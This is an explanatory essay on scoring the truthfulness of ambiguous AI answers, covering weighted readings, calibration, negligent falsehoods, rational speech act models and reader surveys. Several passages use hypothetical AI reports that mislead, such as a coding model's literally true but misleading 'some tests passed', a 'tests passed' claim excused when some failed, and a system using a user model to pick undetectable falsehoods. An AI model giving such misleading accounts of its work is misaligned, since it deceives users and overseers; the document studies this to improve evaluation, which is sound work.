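The evaluator predicted that 70% of readers would learn something true, and across the two responses 70% did. But the weight for Everest is 0.2 too low and the weight for Peter is 0.2 too high. A developer who trained a model on these targets would reward both responses equally, even though the one about Peter misleads five times as many people. With a pass mark of 0.6, both would pass, although the response about Peter should fail. Checking the weights across both responses together wouldn't reveal the mistake, because readers adopted the readings weighted 0.7 exactly 70% of the time. The evaluator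 has to compare each response's weights with many readers' interpretations of that response.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues found the same problem in a related task in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022). For each pair of sentences they used, 100 people had judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The usual measure of calibration sorts predictions into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band. RoBERTa, an older language model they had trained for the task, had an average gap of 0.14. A standard correction, which divides the model's raw scores by one constant before converting them to probabilities, cut this to 0.03. They then compared the model's probabilities with the spread of human judgements on each pair, taking half the sum of the absolute differences. The correction reduced this error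 only from 0.26 to 0.22 on average. In the table above, the same measure gives an error of 0.2 for both responses.

They also showed that comparing a model with the majority's judgement can penalize the right answer. A predictor that exactly reproduced the human judgements for every pair had an average gap of 0.25, which is worse than RoBERTa's. Its top choice always matched the majority's, so it was scored as right every time, but its average confidence was only 75% because people disagreed. An evaluator who correctly gave "tallest" a weight of 0.8 would look underconfident in the same way if the test were whether "tallest" is the most common reading. The weight on each reading has to match the share of listeners who take it.

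Some responses can't reveal a wrong weight. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Answers to Interpretations* that different readings of an ambiguous question can have the same answer. For example, the same building may be the world's tallest whether height is measured to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. A response that names that building is true on both readings, so the target is 1 whatever the weights are. An evaluator who tested the weights on responses like this one would find no errors, and might then rely on them for a pair of buildings that the two measurements rank differently.

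Good calibration doesn't rule out a serious falsehood. Evans and colleagues describe a system that assigns a probability of 90% to each of ten statements, nine clearly true and one clearly false. The system is perfectly calibrated, but it slightly misleads people about the nine true statements and badly misleads them about the false one. An evaluator who gave all ten statements an accuracy score of 0.9 would also be perfectly calibrated and would mislead people in the same way.

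### Answers that make several claims

Readings are alternatives, and a listener usually adopts only one. But a response can make several claims that the listener is supposed to believe together, such as "It will rain in New York, and it will not rain in San Francisco". Evans and colleagues would split this sentence into its two forecasts and check whether either is a negligent falsehood. Averaging across claims would obscure the falsehoods this check is meant to find, because a response with nine true claims and one false one would score 0.9. They warn that judging a whole system by its falsehoods per claim has a similar problem, since the system could improve its rate by adding obvious truths.

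When a response is ambiguous and makes several claims, they suggest splitting it until each piece contains only one claim or one ambiguity. Each ambiguous piece then gets its own weighted average. For example, "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world, and it lies on the border of Nepal and China" splits into an ambiguous claim with a target of 0.788 and a clear claim that evaluators can score directly.

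Splitting a response into claims can also remove context that shows what a claim means. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world, at 8,849 metres" is hardly ambiguous, because the figure shows that "biggest" refers to height. Evans and colleagues ask evaluators to read each claim in the context of earlier ones, but here the figure comes after the claim it clarifies. The interpreter should therefore read the whole response and assign the weights before anyone scores the pieces.

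### From the target to a negligent falsehood

Whether a system has broken the standard that Evans and colleagues propose depends on more than the target. They want to penalize a statement only if it is a negligent falsehood, meaning one that is unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could have recognised as such. They argue that it would be unfair to penalize a system for a statement that all the information available at the time supported.

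They suggest giving each statement two accuracy scores. One comes from evaluators, who can use everything now known, including facts that came to light later. The other comes from a benchmark, a group of AI systems that developers train to predict the evaluators' scores using limited resources. A statement is a negligent falsehood if both scores fall below a set threshold. The benchmark must be separate from the system being evaluated. Otherwise, a company could escape blame by deploying a weaker system.

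For an ambiguous statement, the weighted sum replaces the single accuracy score. Suppose mountain volumes are less certain, so the benchmark scores the two readings of the Everest sentence 0.95 and 0.40, with a threshold of 0.6.

| Audience | Target from the evaluators' scores | Target from the benchmark's scores | Negligent falsehood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.788 | 0.840 | No |
| Class studying volume | 0.308 | 0.565 | Yes |

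If the benchmark had assigned 0.60 to the volume reading, its target for the class would have been 0.705. The statement would then have been probably false for that audience, but not negligent.

Evans and colleagues leave open how to combine the two sets of scores, and combining them before or after averaging can change the verdict. For example, a response may have two equally likely readings, which the evaluators score 0.9 and 0.1 and the benchmark scores 0.1 and 0.9. Both averages are 0.5, so the response fails. Yet neither reading is a negligent falsehood by itself, because the first is almost certainly true and the second is a mistake that the benchmark would have made too. An evaluator can avoid this result by taking the higher of the two scores for each reading before averaging, which gives 0.9.

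Evaluators must also choose the threshold. Evans and colleagues expect it to vary by domain and to rise as AI systems improve. It should also depend on how confident a statement sounds. They note that a claim that is more likely true than not could still be unacceptable if it conveyed far more certainty than it deserved.

The full procedure is too slow to apply to every sentence a model produces. Evans and colleagues suggest predicting its result with a faster method, and keeping the full procedure for statements where the prediction is very uncertain or someone is willing to pay for it.

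### A dangerous reading that few people adopt

An average can hide a severely false reading if only a minority of listeners would adopt it. Suppose a patient should take a tablet once every two weeks, and a model says to take it "biweekly". If 85% of patients understand this correctly and 15% take the tablet twice a week, which is four times the correct dose, the target is still 0.85. That is higher than the target for the Everest sentence.

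Evans and colleagues recognise a similar problem with averaging accuracy scores over everything a system says, because many half-truths can outweigh a clear lie. They suggest replacing each accuracy score with a penalty of (1 − accuracy) raised to a power k. When k is high, clear falsehoods keep nearly their full penalty and small inaccuracies receive almost none.

Raising penalties to the power k works for ambiguous responses only if evaluators apply the exponent to each reading before averaging. With k = 1, an unambiguous but slightly inaccurate response that scores 0.8 gets a larger penalty than the "biweekly" response, 0.20 against 0.15. With k = 3 applied to each reading, the inaccurate response's penalty falls to 0.008 while the "biweekly" response's stays at 0.15, which is a more sensible order. But if evaluators average first and then cube the result, the "biweekly" response's penalty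 is 0.15³, or about 0.003, and it again ranks higher.

Even the corrected penalty measures only how far a reading is from the truth, so a false reading that leads a patient to take four times the dose gets almost the same penalty as one that gives a reader the wrong idea about Everest's volume. The FTC deals with this by also asking whether a claim is likely to affect what consumers do, which it generally presumes for claims about health and safety. Evans and colleagues leave actual damage out of their standard because it is difficult and expensive to trace. The FTC's test is easier to apply because it concerns likely effects and doesn't require proof of harm.

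For answers that people may act on, it would be safer to report both the weighted average and the lowest accuracy score among readings above a stated weight. The "biweekly" response would get 0.85 and 0. The model could fix the problem by writing "every two weeks" instead, which would get 1 and 1.

### Audiences that read the same words differently

The footnote's definition of a weight averages over listeners, which can produce a number that describes none of them. Suppose a model tells users that the temperature will reach 30 tomorrow, and the correct forecast is 30 degrees Celsius. Nearly all European users will understand this correctly, so their target is close to 1. If 90% of American users are misled because they assume Fahrenheit, their target is 0.1. With equal numbers of each, the overall target is about 0.55, the same as if 55% of each group had understood the answer.

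Evaluators can fix much of this by weighting the readings separately for each audience. The FTC judges an advertisement aimed at a particular group by its effect on a reasonable member of that group. It holds that terminally ill people may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims about a cure, and it judges drug advertisements aimed at doctors in light of what doctors know. A chatbot's audience is often clear from the conversation. A benchmark question has no real user, so its designers would have to specify an audience.

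Dividing listeners into groups doesn't capture the differences between individuals within a group. *Truthfulness standards and credibility*, a critique of *Truthful AI*, argues that by disregarding individual listeners' reactions, *Truthful AI* leaves a gap that is hard to close. A system needs a good model of a user to reliably avoid misleading them, but a capable system could also use that model to choose falsehoods the user won't detect. Weights averaged over a group would miss a sentence that a system chose because one person was likely to misread it.

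### Who decides which readings to list

The formula needs a list of readings, and someone has to write it. The Everest example treats "tallest" as a single reading, but a mountain's height can be measured from sea level or from its base. Measured from its base on the ocean floor, Mauna Kea in Hawaii is taller than Everest. Suppose an evaluator divides the weight of 0.8 into 0.6 for height above sea level and 0.2 for height from the base. The target falls to

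T = 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.596

This would turn a pass into a fail if the threshold were 0.6. However, the average is less fragile than this suggests, because the score changed only because the first evaluator had scored "tallest" as though every listener meant height above sea level. If that evaluator had allowed for both ways of measuring, the score for "tallest" would have been 0.74, and the original two-item list would also have given 0.596. Scoring by the least favourable reading is more fragile, since one more false item on the list can bring the score close to 0.

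Software could write the list of readings, which would at least make it consistent. Nahum and colleagues ask a language model to generate clarifications of a question, group those that mean the same thing, and treat each group as one reading. They weight a reading either by its share of the clarifications or by a language model's separate estimate of how plausible it is. They added the second option because readings are often not equally likely. "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?" probably refers to US currency, though Canada and Australia have ten-dollar bills too. Weighting the two readings of the Everest sentence equally would give a score of 0.50 instead of 0.788.

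The results suggest that such lists still need checking. Nahum and colleagues used them to tell ambiguous inputs from unambiguous ones in three datasets. Their method averaged 63.34, where guessing scores 50 and a perfect detector scores 100. That beat the 60.85 scored by methods that also generate and compare answers, but it is not far above chance. They tested the method on questions and other requests, and a model might be better or worse at listing the readings of a response.

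Some misleading statements don't fit on a list. *Truthfulness standards and credibility* points out that people learn from a speaker's choice to say something as well as from its content. In one example, a user takes "Kittens are cute" as a signal that a nuclear launch has occurred. If the system produces that sentence when there has been no launch, the sentence's accuracy about kittens is irrelevant. The weighted average can handle this case because "there has been a launch" is a reading with a very high weight for that user.

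Another of its examples is harder: "Steve is the kind of guy who'd wear slippers to a baseball game." Hearing this changes a listener's guesses about many of Steve's traits, some for the better and some for the worse. No short list of claims covers them all, and someone would have to decide which traits matter.

Evaluators can reserve some weight for readings that nobody thought of, to show how much those readings could change the target. If they reserve 0.05 in the Everest example and scale the other weights down, the listed readings contribute 0.95 × 0.788, or about 0.749. The target then lies between 0.749, if all the missing readings are false, and 0.799, if they are all true. For the sentence about Steve, the reserved weight would have to be so large that the range would be too wide to be much help to a grader.

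## Inferring what a speaker meant with rational speech acts and signalling games

An evaluator needs a weight for every reading to compute a weighted average. Surveys of readers can supply the weights, but nobody can run a survey for each sentence a language model writes. Linguists and cognitive scientists have built models that calculate the weights instead, by treating speaking as a choice between possible sentences. If a speaker passed over a clearer sentence, the listener can often infer what the speaker meant by considering why.

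### Signalling games

The philosopher David Lewis studied the simplest form of this problem in *Convention* (1969). In his signalling games, a sender sees which state the world is in and sends a signal. A receiver, who sees only the signal, chooses a response. Both players win if the response suits the state, so neither has a reason to mislead the other. In Lewis's best-known example, from the American Revolution, a church sexton in Boston hangs one lantern if the British army is coming by land and two if by sea, and Paul Revere warns people to expect an attack by that route.

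The opposite code would have worked just as well. Both codes are equilibria, meaning that neither man could do better by changing only his own behaviour. Some equilibria are useless. Suppose the two routes are equally likely, the sexton always hangs one lantern, and Revere always prepares for an attack by land. They succeed only half the time, but this is still an equilibrium because Revere can learn nothing from a signal that never changes, and improving the signal wouldn't help the sexton while Revere ignores it.

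Shared interests therefore don't settle what a signal means. *Pragmatic reasoning through semantic inference* (Bergen, Levy and Goodman, 2016) discusses a game with a short signal, a long signal, a common meaning and a rare one. Using the short signal for the common meaning saves effort, but the reverse code is also an equilibrium as long as successful communication is worth the extra effort. People who play a game like this once, with no chance to agree on a code, still tend to find the efficient one. In ordinary language they have more information, because words already have dictionary meanings.

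### The rational speech act model

*Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) starts from those dictionary meanings. Researchers call its approach the rational speech act (RSA) model. The basic version, which *Practical introduction to RSA* (2021) calls "vanilla RSA", has three layers.

The literal listener is an idealised hearer who uses only the dictionary meaning of the words and prior probabilities. This listener rules out every state in which the response r would be false, and otherwise keeps their earlier beliefs:

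L0(i | r) ∝ P(i) if r is true in state i, and 0 if r is false

The prior, P(i), is the probability the listener assigned to i before hearing anything. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the values still need rescaling to sum to 1. For now, i stands for a state of the world, and the matching reading is the claim that the world is in that state.

The pragmatic speaker knows the state and picks words according to how well the literal listener will recover it:

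S1(r | i) ∝ exp(α × [log L0(i | r) − c(r)])

The speaker compares r with a set of alternative responses, which the researcher must supply. The cost term, c(r), makes long or awkward responses less attractive. The rationality parameter, α, controls how reliably the speaker picks the best response. At α = 0 the speaker chooses at random among the true responses, and at large α almost always chooses the best one. Without costs, the formula raises L0(i | r) to the power α.

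The pragmatic listener works backwards from the words by asking how likely a speaker would have been to choose them in each state:

L1(i | r) ∝ P(i) × S1(r | i)

In their 2016 review, *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, Goodman and Frank explain that the rational speech acts framework replaces Grice's list of conversational rules, such as "be relevant" and "be informative", with the single principle that a speaker weighs how much a response helps the listener against the effort of producing it. An evaluator could use the result, L1(i | r), as the weight w(i).

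### "Some of the tests passed"

Suppose a coding model reports, "Some of the tests passed." The sentence is literally true even if all of them passed, but most people would conclude that some failed. Bergen and colleagues work through the same case with students who pass a test. Their example has two states, "all passed" and "some but not all passed", and two responses, "some" and "all". The states are equally likely, neither response carries a penalty, and α is 1.

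| Step | All passed | Some but not all passed |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's belief after "some" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Literal listener's belief after "all" | 1 | 0 |
| Chance that the speaker says "some" in this state | 1/3 | 1 |
| Chance that the speaker says "all" in this state | 2/3 | 0 |
| Pragmatic listener's belief after "some" | 0.25 | 0.75 |

If all the tests passed, "all" would give the literal listener a belief of 1 in the truth, and "some" a belief of 0.5. The speaker therefore says "all" twice as often, which leaves "some" a probability of 1/3. If some tests failed, "all" is false and the speaker has to say "some". A speaker who saw failures is thus three times as likely to say "some", so a listener who hears it assigns "some but not all" a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75.

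At α = 2, the speaker squares the literal listener's beliefs before comparing them. A speaker who saw every test pass now says "some" only one time in five, so the weight of "some but not all" rises to 1 / (1 + 1/5) = 0.83. For any α, the weight is (2^α + 1) / (2^α + 2), which approaches 1 as α increases. It is already 0.67 at α = 0, because a speaker who chooses at random among true responses always says "some" after seeing failures but only half the time after seeing every test pass.

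The weights can now go into the target. If all the tests passed, the reading "some but not all" has an accuracy score of 0 and "all" has a score of 1:

T = 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.25

At α = 2 the target would be 0.17. If three of five tests passed, the targets would be 0.75 and 0.83. The calculation thus lowers the score of a literally true report because it suggests failures that didn't happen, just as a strict grader marks down "Peter has one child" when Peter has two.

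However, part of the low score comes from the listener's earlier ignorance. If the model had said only "The tests have finished", the listener would still have given "all passed" a probability of 0.5, and the response would have scored 0.5 despite containing nothing false. The change in the listener's probability is more informative. "Some of the tests passed" moved it from 0.5 to 0.25, away from the truth.

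An evaluator could also separate what listeners take the response to claim from what they already believed. Suppose half the listeners understand "some but not all", and the other half understand "at least some" and consider the two states equally likely. Their average belief in "some but not all" is then 0.75. Since "some but not all" is false and "at least some" is true, the target is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, twice the earlier figure. This version is closer to what Evans and colleagues proposed, because they assign weights to claims. But it requires an assumption about how listeners divide that the basic model doesn't provide.

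### How the prior, the alternatives and the cost change the answer

The figure of 0.75 depends on every input. The table changes one or two at a time and keeps α at 1.

| Assumptions | Weight of "some but not all" |
|---|---|
| Equal priors, alternatives "some" and "all" | 0.75 |
| Listener expected "all passed" with probability 0.8 | 0.36 |
| Listener expected "all passed" with probability 0.2 | 0.96 |
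| "Some but not all" added as an alternative, at no cost | 0.50 |
| "Some but not all" added, with a cost of log 4 | 0.67 |

Someone whose tests nearly always pass will mostly keep believing that they did, even after hearing "some". In the second row, the wording raises the probability of failures from the literal listener's 0.2 to 0.36, which is still below one half. This result also depends on how the literal listener is defined. The one in Goodman and Frank's review uses the prior, whereas the one in Frank and Goodman's original model treats every state that fits the words as equally likely. With the original version, the probability is 0.43.

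The last two rows concern what linguists call the symmetry problem. "Some" suggests "not all" because the speaker could have said "all". But the speaker could also have said "some but not all", and by the same reasoning "some" should suggest that this stronger phrase is false and that every test passed. If both alternatives have zero cost, the two inferences cancel out. Bergen and colleagues solve the problem by assigning longer phrases a higher cost. Speakers often avoid the longer phrase because it takes more effort, so the listener learns less from its absence. A cost of log 4 makes the phrase a quarter as attractive to the speaker, which partly restores the inference to "not all", and at very high costs the weight returns to 0.75.

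This solution lets the researcher include any grammatical sentence as an alternative, without a special rule for excluding some, but the cost then determines how strong the inference is. Bergen and colleagues assume only that longer phrases have higher costs. That assumption gives the correct direction for the inference, but the evaluator's estimate could still be anywhere between 0.50 and 0.75.

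### What the speaker knew

The calculation so far assumes that the speaker has seen every result. A speaker who knows only that the first test passed can't say "all" without risking a falsehood. In the model, this speaker averages the logarithm of the literal listener's belief in each state that might be true. If some tests might have failed, the average for "all" includes the logarithm of 0, which is minus infinity, so the speaker never says it. The listener then learns nothing about failures from "some", and the weight of "some but not all" stays at 0.5. If the listener thinks there is an even chance that the speaker saw every result, the weight is 0.60.

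In *Knowledge and Implicature*, Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013) tested whether people reason like this. Fifty online participants read short stories, including one about Laura, whose company gets letters that "almost always" have checks inside. Three letters arrive. Laura says on the phone that she has looked at one, two or all three, and that some of the letters have checks inside. Participants then divided $100 among zero, one, two and three checks, according to how likely they thought each number was.

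When Laura had looked at all three letters, participants bet less on three checks than on two. When she had looked at only one or two letters, this difference disappeared, and participants bet more on three checks than they had when she had looked at all three letters. A literal listener would have bet the same way each time, because the sentence about the checks and the background information didn't change.

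A second experiment with fifty participants replaced "some" with numbers. If Laura had looked at two letters and said that one had a check inside, participants bet more on one check than on three, but not more on one than on two. This makes sense, because the unopened letter might have contained a second check. By the same reasoning, people should take "Peter has one child" to mean "exactly one" from Peter's sister, but perhaps not from someone who once saw him at a school gate.

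The model's predictions correlated at 0.96 with the average bets across both experiments, with a typical error of 9 points on the 100-point scale. Several choices helped produce this fit. Goodman and Stuhlmüller left out trials in which participants doubted that Laura knew as much, or as little, as the story intended, which removed 45 of the 150 trials in the first experiment. They also set α to 3.4 and the prior probability that any given letter had a check inside to 62%, the values that best matched the bets. At 62%, all three letters would have checks only 24% of the time, which is low for something that "almost always" happens.

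They repeated the analysis on all the trials, using each participant's own stated expectations as the prior. The correlation was 0.95, which answers much of the concern about the prior, although they still fitted α and one other parameter to the data. For individual participants, the median correlation was only 0.75. An evaluator could therefore trust the model more to predict how a group of readers will divide over the meaning of a response than how one of them will understand it.

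### Which question the speaker was answering

If a user asks only whether anything passed, the answer is yes whether only some passed or all did, so a speaker who cares only about that question has no reason to distinguish the two states. Goodman and Frank describe a version of the model in which the speaker counts a listener as successful if the listener gets the right answer to the question, even if they are wrong about everything else. In this version, the weight of "some but not all" is 0.5. The weight is 0.64 if the listener thinks the speaker was equally likely to be answering "Did anything pass?" and "Did they all pass?".

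The general formula for this kind of double uncertainty adds a variable s for the type of speaker:

L1(i, s | r) ∝ P(i) × P(s) × S1(r | i, s)

The listener infers i and s jointly, and the evaluator then sums over s to get a weight for each i. The variable s can stand for the question, the speaker's knowledge or the meanings of the speaker's words.

Goodman and Frank explain exaggeration through the listener's uncertainty about which question the speaker is answering. If someone says that an electric kettle cost $1,000, the listener finds that price implausible and infers that the speaker was probably answering a different question, namely how they felt about the price. Goodman and Frank report that models of this type account for almost all the explainable variation in how people interpret figurative language.

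But a model that explains exaggeration can also be used to excuse false reports. In the example with two equally likely questions, the speaker will sometimes say "all of the tests passed" when some failed, because a user who only wanted to know whether anything passed still gets the right answer. A listener who hears "all" therefore still thinks there is a 30% chance that some tests failed. This reasoning may be acceptable in a conversation about kettles, but an evaluator who applied it to a software report would give credit for a false statement.

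### What the speaker's words mean

The basic model can't distinguish two responses with the same literal meaning. "John can finish the homework" and "John has the ability to finish the homework" are true in the same situations, but the longer one suggests that he won't. Bergen and colleagues prove that if the literal listener interprets two responses identically, so will every later listener, no matter how many layers the model has. The speaker uses the longer response less often, but by the same factor in every state, so the listener learns nothing from its length.

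Their solution is to make the listener unsure which meanings each phrase can have. Suppose α is 1, a common meaning has a prior of 2/3, and a rare one has 1/3. The short phrase covers both meanings, and the long phrase is half as attractive to the speaker because of its length. The listener doesn't know whether the speaker reserves the long phrase for the rare meaning or the common one. If it is reserved for the rare meaning, a speaker who intends that meaning will use it 60% of the time, because the short phrase would probably mislead the listener. If it is reserved for the common meaning, a speaker who intends that meaning will use it only 43% of the time, because the listener would usually understand the short phrase correctly. On hearing the long phrase, the listener therefore raises the probability of the rare meaning from 0.33 to 0.41.

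*Reasoning about literal meanings*, a chapter of an online textbook, applies the idea to short answers. Someone asks which of Anne and Bob came to a party. "Anne" suggests that Bob stayed away, and "Anne or both" suggests that the speaker isn't sure about him, although both answers are literally true whenever Anne came. The chapter's model explains the difference by allowing "Anne" to mean either "only Anne" or "Anne and perhaps Bob". A grader could analyse a model's answer of "Malia" to the question about the Obamas' children in the same way.

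Evaluators should distinguish the probabilities these models assign to word meanings from what the listener comes to believe. In the tests example, suppose the listener thinks "some" is equally likely to mean "at least some" or "some but not all" in the speaker's dictionary. With α = 1, a listener who hears "some" gives the narrower meaning a probability of only 0.43 but is 86% sure that some tests failed. A speaker who uses "some" to mean "at least some" would usually have said "all" if everything had passed, so the listener infers failures under either dictionary. If all the tests did pass, an evaluator who sets the target from the word-meaning probabilities gets 0.57, while one who uses the listener's beliefs gets 0.14. With a target of 0.57, the response counts as mostly accurate even though it left the listener 86% sure of something false.

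Different models explain the same inference in different ways. *Joint Inference in Pragmatic Reasoning*, an outline of a research project, addresses how to predict which readings of a sentence people prefer and how strongly. It compares three models, in which the listener is uncertain about what the speaker's words mean, the grammatical structure of the sentence, or the question being addressed, and notes that their predictions sometimes differ.

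*GI-RSA for Nested Aristotelians* describes a model by Michael Franke and Leon Bergen in which the speaker chooses a grammatical analysis along with the words. Sentences such as "Some of the aliens drank all of their water" have eight possible analyses, and the listener adds up the probabilities of all of them to infer which of seven states the world is in. This comes closer to what a grader needs than the dictionary models do, because an analysis the speaker chooses is an intended reading rather than just a habit of using words a certain way.

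### Iterated best response

Franke and the linguist Gerhard Jäger were the main developers of a related method from game theory called iterated best response. It usually starts with the same literal listener. In each round, one player works out the best reply to the other's current strategy, and the rounds continue until neither strategy changes. The starting point determines which of Lewis's many equilibria the players reach.

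In the tests example, a speaker who saw every test pass always says "all", since it makes the literal listener certain. A speaker who saw failures says "some". The listener's best response is then to always interpret "some" as "some but not all". Further rounds change nothing, so the method stops there and gives "some but not all" a weight of 1. If all the tests passed, the target is 0.

The prior doesn't change the result for iterated best response. If a listener was 80% sure that every test had passed, the RSA model with α = 1 would give "some but not all" a weight of 0.36, but iterated best response would still give it 1. Iterated best response assumes that speakers never choose the second-best phrase, so hearing "some" rules out that every test passed, however likely that seemed before.

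The RSA model can also run for more rounds. With equal priors and α = 1, the weight rises from 0.75 after one round to 0.83 after two and 0.875 after three, and slowly approaches 1. One round at α = 2 gives the same result as two rounds at α = 1, so an evaluator who found that 83% of readers inferred failures couldn't tell from this sentence alone whether readers expect careful speakers or reason through an extra round.

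Goodman and Frank report that people generally did no better than chance in games that required extra rounds of reasoning, although a later study found deeper reasoning in about 15% of participants. Goodman and Stuhlmüller argue that their results also favour a single round of reasoning and a speaker who doesn't always choose the best phrase.

Iterated best response is still useful when a grader only needs to know which reading a cooperative speaker would expect the listener to adopt. It is much less suitable for estimating what share of readers will adopt that reading, because in simple cases like this one it always predicts that everyone will agree.

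### How well the RSA model predicts listeners

Frank and Goodman tested their model with sets of three objects that differed in colour, shape or texture. A set might contain a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. If a speaker says "blue", the literal listener can't tell which blue object the speaker means. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits only one object. With α = 1 and equal priors, the model gives the blue square a probability of 0.60 and the blue circle 0.40.

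*Supplementary Materials for Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) describes the experiment in more detail. Each of 745 people completed one trial. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. A second group was told that the speaker had used an unknown word and bet on which object it referred to, which gave Frank and Goodman a measured prior. A third group was given a real word and bet on the object. The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the bets about speakers and 0.99 with the bets about listeners. The correlation for listeners fell to 0.87 when trials in which the model predicted 0% or 100% were excluded.

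Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, argue that most of these trials didn't test the model's central idea. In about a third of them the word fitted only one object, and in about 40% reasoning could not narrow down the possibilities. Only about 17% were like the example with the blue square, where considering what else the speaker could have said favours one object.

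They ran a larger version with 3,374 participants and compared the RSA model with a literal listener, which uses the measured prior but ignores the speaker's choices. The RSA model again predicted listeners well, with a correlation of 0.87, but the literal listener fit better. Across three experiments, they found only modest signs that listeners reasoned about the speaker.

Speakers, however, were more informative than the model predicted. When one word fitted only the intended object and the other fitted two, the formula with α = 1 predicts that speakers will choose the more precise word two thirds of the time. They chose it 94% of the time when it named a shape and 90% when it named a colour, which corresponds to an α between 3 and 4. Listeners mostly did not take advantage of this. The α that describes how people speak can therefore be far too high for predicting how they interpret others.

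Defenders of the model can reply that a single online trial with coloured shapes gives people little reason to think about the speaker. The letters experiment is a better test, because participants changed their interpretation when Laura's knowledge changed. Goodman and Frank also present RSA as a framework for comparing many possible speakers and listeners, so the failure of one simple version doesn't refute the rest. That is a good defence of a research programme, but an evaluator has to choose one version and use its numbers.

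### Why a good fit doesn't guarantee a good weight

A high correlation shows that predictions and observations rise and fall together, but the predictions can still be wrong. Suppose a model assigns weights of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 to the misleading readings of four responses, while the shares of readers who adopt those readings are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the first weight is three times the observed share.

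An earlier replication, whose results Sikos and colleagues reprint, shows how this can happen with real listeners. The objects were a green circle, a green square and a blue circle. When 240 people guessed the object without understanding the word, 12% chose the green circle, 30% the green square and 58% the blue circle. Of two other groups of 180, one heard "green" and the other heard "circle". For both words, reasoning about the speaker's alternatives favours the green circle. The table applies the formula from Frank and Goodman's original model to the first group's shares, for several values of α.

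| Word | Literal listener with the measured prior | RSA, α = 1 | RSA, α = 2 | RSA, α = 3 | Listeners who chose the green circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Green" | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| "Circle" | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.35 |

Sikos and colleagues conclude that listeners reasoned about the speaker when they heard "green" but mostly followed the prior when they heard "circle". The calculation suggests a milder conclusion, since twice as many people chose the green circle after "circle" as the literal listener predicts. But no single value of α fits both words. Setting α to 3 to fit the result for "green" would overestimate the result for "circle" by 13 points, and setting it to 2 to fit "circle" would underestimate "green" by 14.

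If a response were false only on that reading, the 13-point error would lower its target from 0.65 to 0.52, and the response would fail at a pass mark of 0.6.

An evaluator could reduce the risk by fitting α to some responses and testing it on others. If a survey found that 90% of readers take "some of the tests passed" to mean that some failed, then α would be 3, assuming equal priors and no costs. The evaluator could use this value to predict how readers will interpret "Anne" or "Peter has one child", and trust the model only if a second survey matches the predictions. Sentences with different words and different likely alternatives would make the best test, because the table shows that even "green" and "circle" can require different values of α.

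Free text also makes the alternatives harder to list. The experiments above offer the speaker a handful of words, but a language model could have written countless other sentences. Goodman and Frank acknowledge that nobody has a full theory of which alternatives people consider, and that the calculations can become impractical when there are many states or responses. An evaluator could ask software to suggest a short list, but adding or removing one phrase can change a weight, as "some but not all" changed one from 0.75 to 0.50.

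The direction of an inference is more reliable than its size. Bergen and colleagues varied the prior, the costs and the equivalent of α over a wide range and found that "some" always moved the listener towards "not all". An evaluator can use the model to notice that a literally true report suggests failures, and then calculate the target under several plausible settings. In the tests example, if all the tests passed, the targets range from 0.04 to 0.64 across the settings in the earlier table, so the evaluator would have to survey readers before scoring the report. Even the direction depends on assuming that the speaker chose "some" to inform the listener, which may not hold for a language model or for anyone who benefits from being unclear.

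## Measuring how people read an answer

An evaluator can survey readers to find out how many take "some of the tests passed" to mean that some failed. The evaluator should show them the question and the response, hide the actual test results, and ask what the response claims, not whether it is true.

### Three ways to ask

Evaluators can ask each reader to pick one interpretation ("forced choice"), to mark every interpretation the response could reasonably have (the marked options are the "response set"), or to give each interpretation a probability. Goodman and Stuhlmüller used the probability format by having participants divide $100 among the possible numbers of checks, and surveys of what "probably" conveys often use it too.

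The response format affects the target even if readers' beliefs stay the same. Suppose 100 people read "Peter has one child" when Peter has two. Twenty are certain it means "exactly one", and twenty are certain it means "at least one". The other sixty think "exactly one" is 70% likely and "at least one" is 30% likely. Those sixty all choose "exactly one" if they have to pick a single reading, and they mark both if they can.

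| Format | "Exactly one" (false) | "At least one" (true) | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one | 80 readers pick it | 20 readers pick it | 0.20 |
| Mark every reasonable reading | 80 readers mark it | 80 readers mark it | 0.50 |
| Give probabilities | 62% on average | 38% on average | 0.38 |

The marks add up to 160, so the evaluator has to rescale them before using them as weights. They make poor weights, because a reading that someone considers barely possible counts as much as one they nearly believe. They are more useful for estimating how many people could be misled, which matters to an evaluator who scores a response by its least favourable common reading.

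Asking people to pick one reading shows which they would act on if they couldn't ask for clarification. Asking them to give each reading a probability also shows how unsure they are, and comes closest to the average that Evans and colleagues suggest. But a list of readings can suggest interpretations people hadn't considered. Someone who took "Peter has one child" to mean "exactly one" may never have thought of an alternative. It would be safer to ask readers to explain the response in their own words before showing them the list.

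### How forced choices can select a worse judge

Surveying people about every response is expensive, so developers often use a judge model, a language model that rates responses in place of people. They usually choose a judge by comparing its ratings with people's ratings on a small set of examples. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this comparison can lead developers to choose the wrong judge when more than one rating is reasonable.

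Their framework separates three decisions: how raters give their answers, how the evaluator combines them, and how the evaluator measures agreement between people and the judge. The table applies their four ways of combining answers to the readers of "Peter has one child". In each pair of numbers, "exactly one" comes first.

| Way of combining answers | Result | Suitable measure of agreement |
|---|---|---|
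| Most common pick | 1, 0 | Share of items on which judge and people match |
| Share of picks | 0.80, 0.20 | Distance between two probability distributions |
| Readings marked by at least half | 1, 1 | Whether the judge's pick is among them |
| Share of readers marking each reading | 0.80, 0.80 | Mean squared error |

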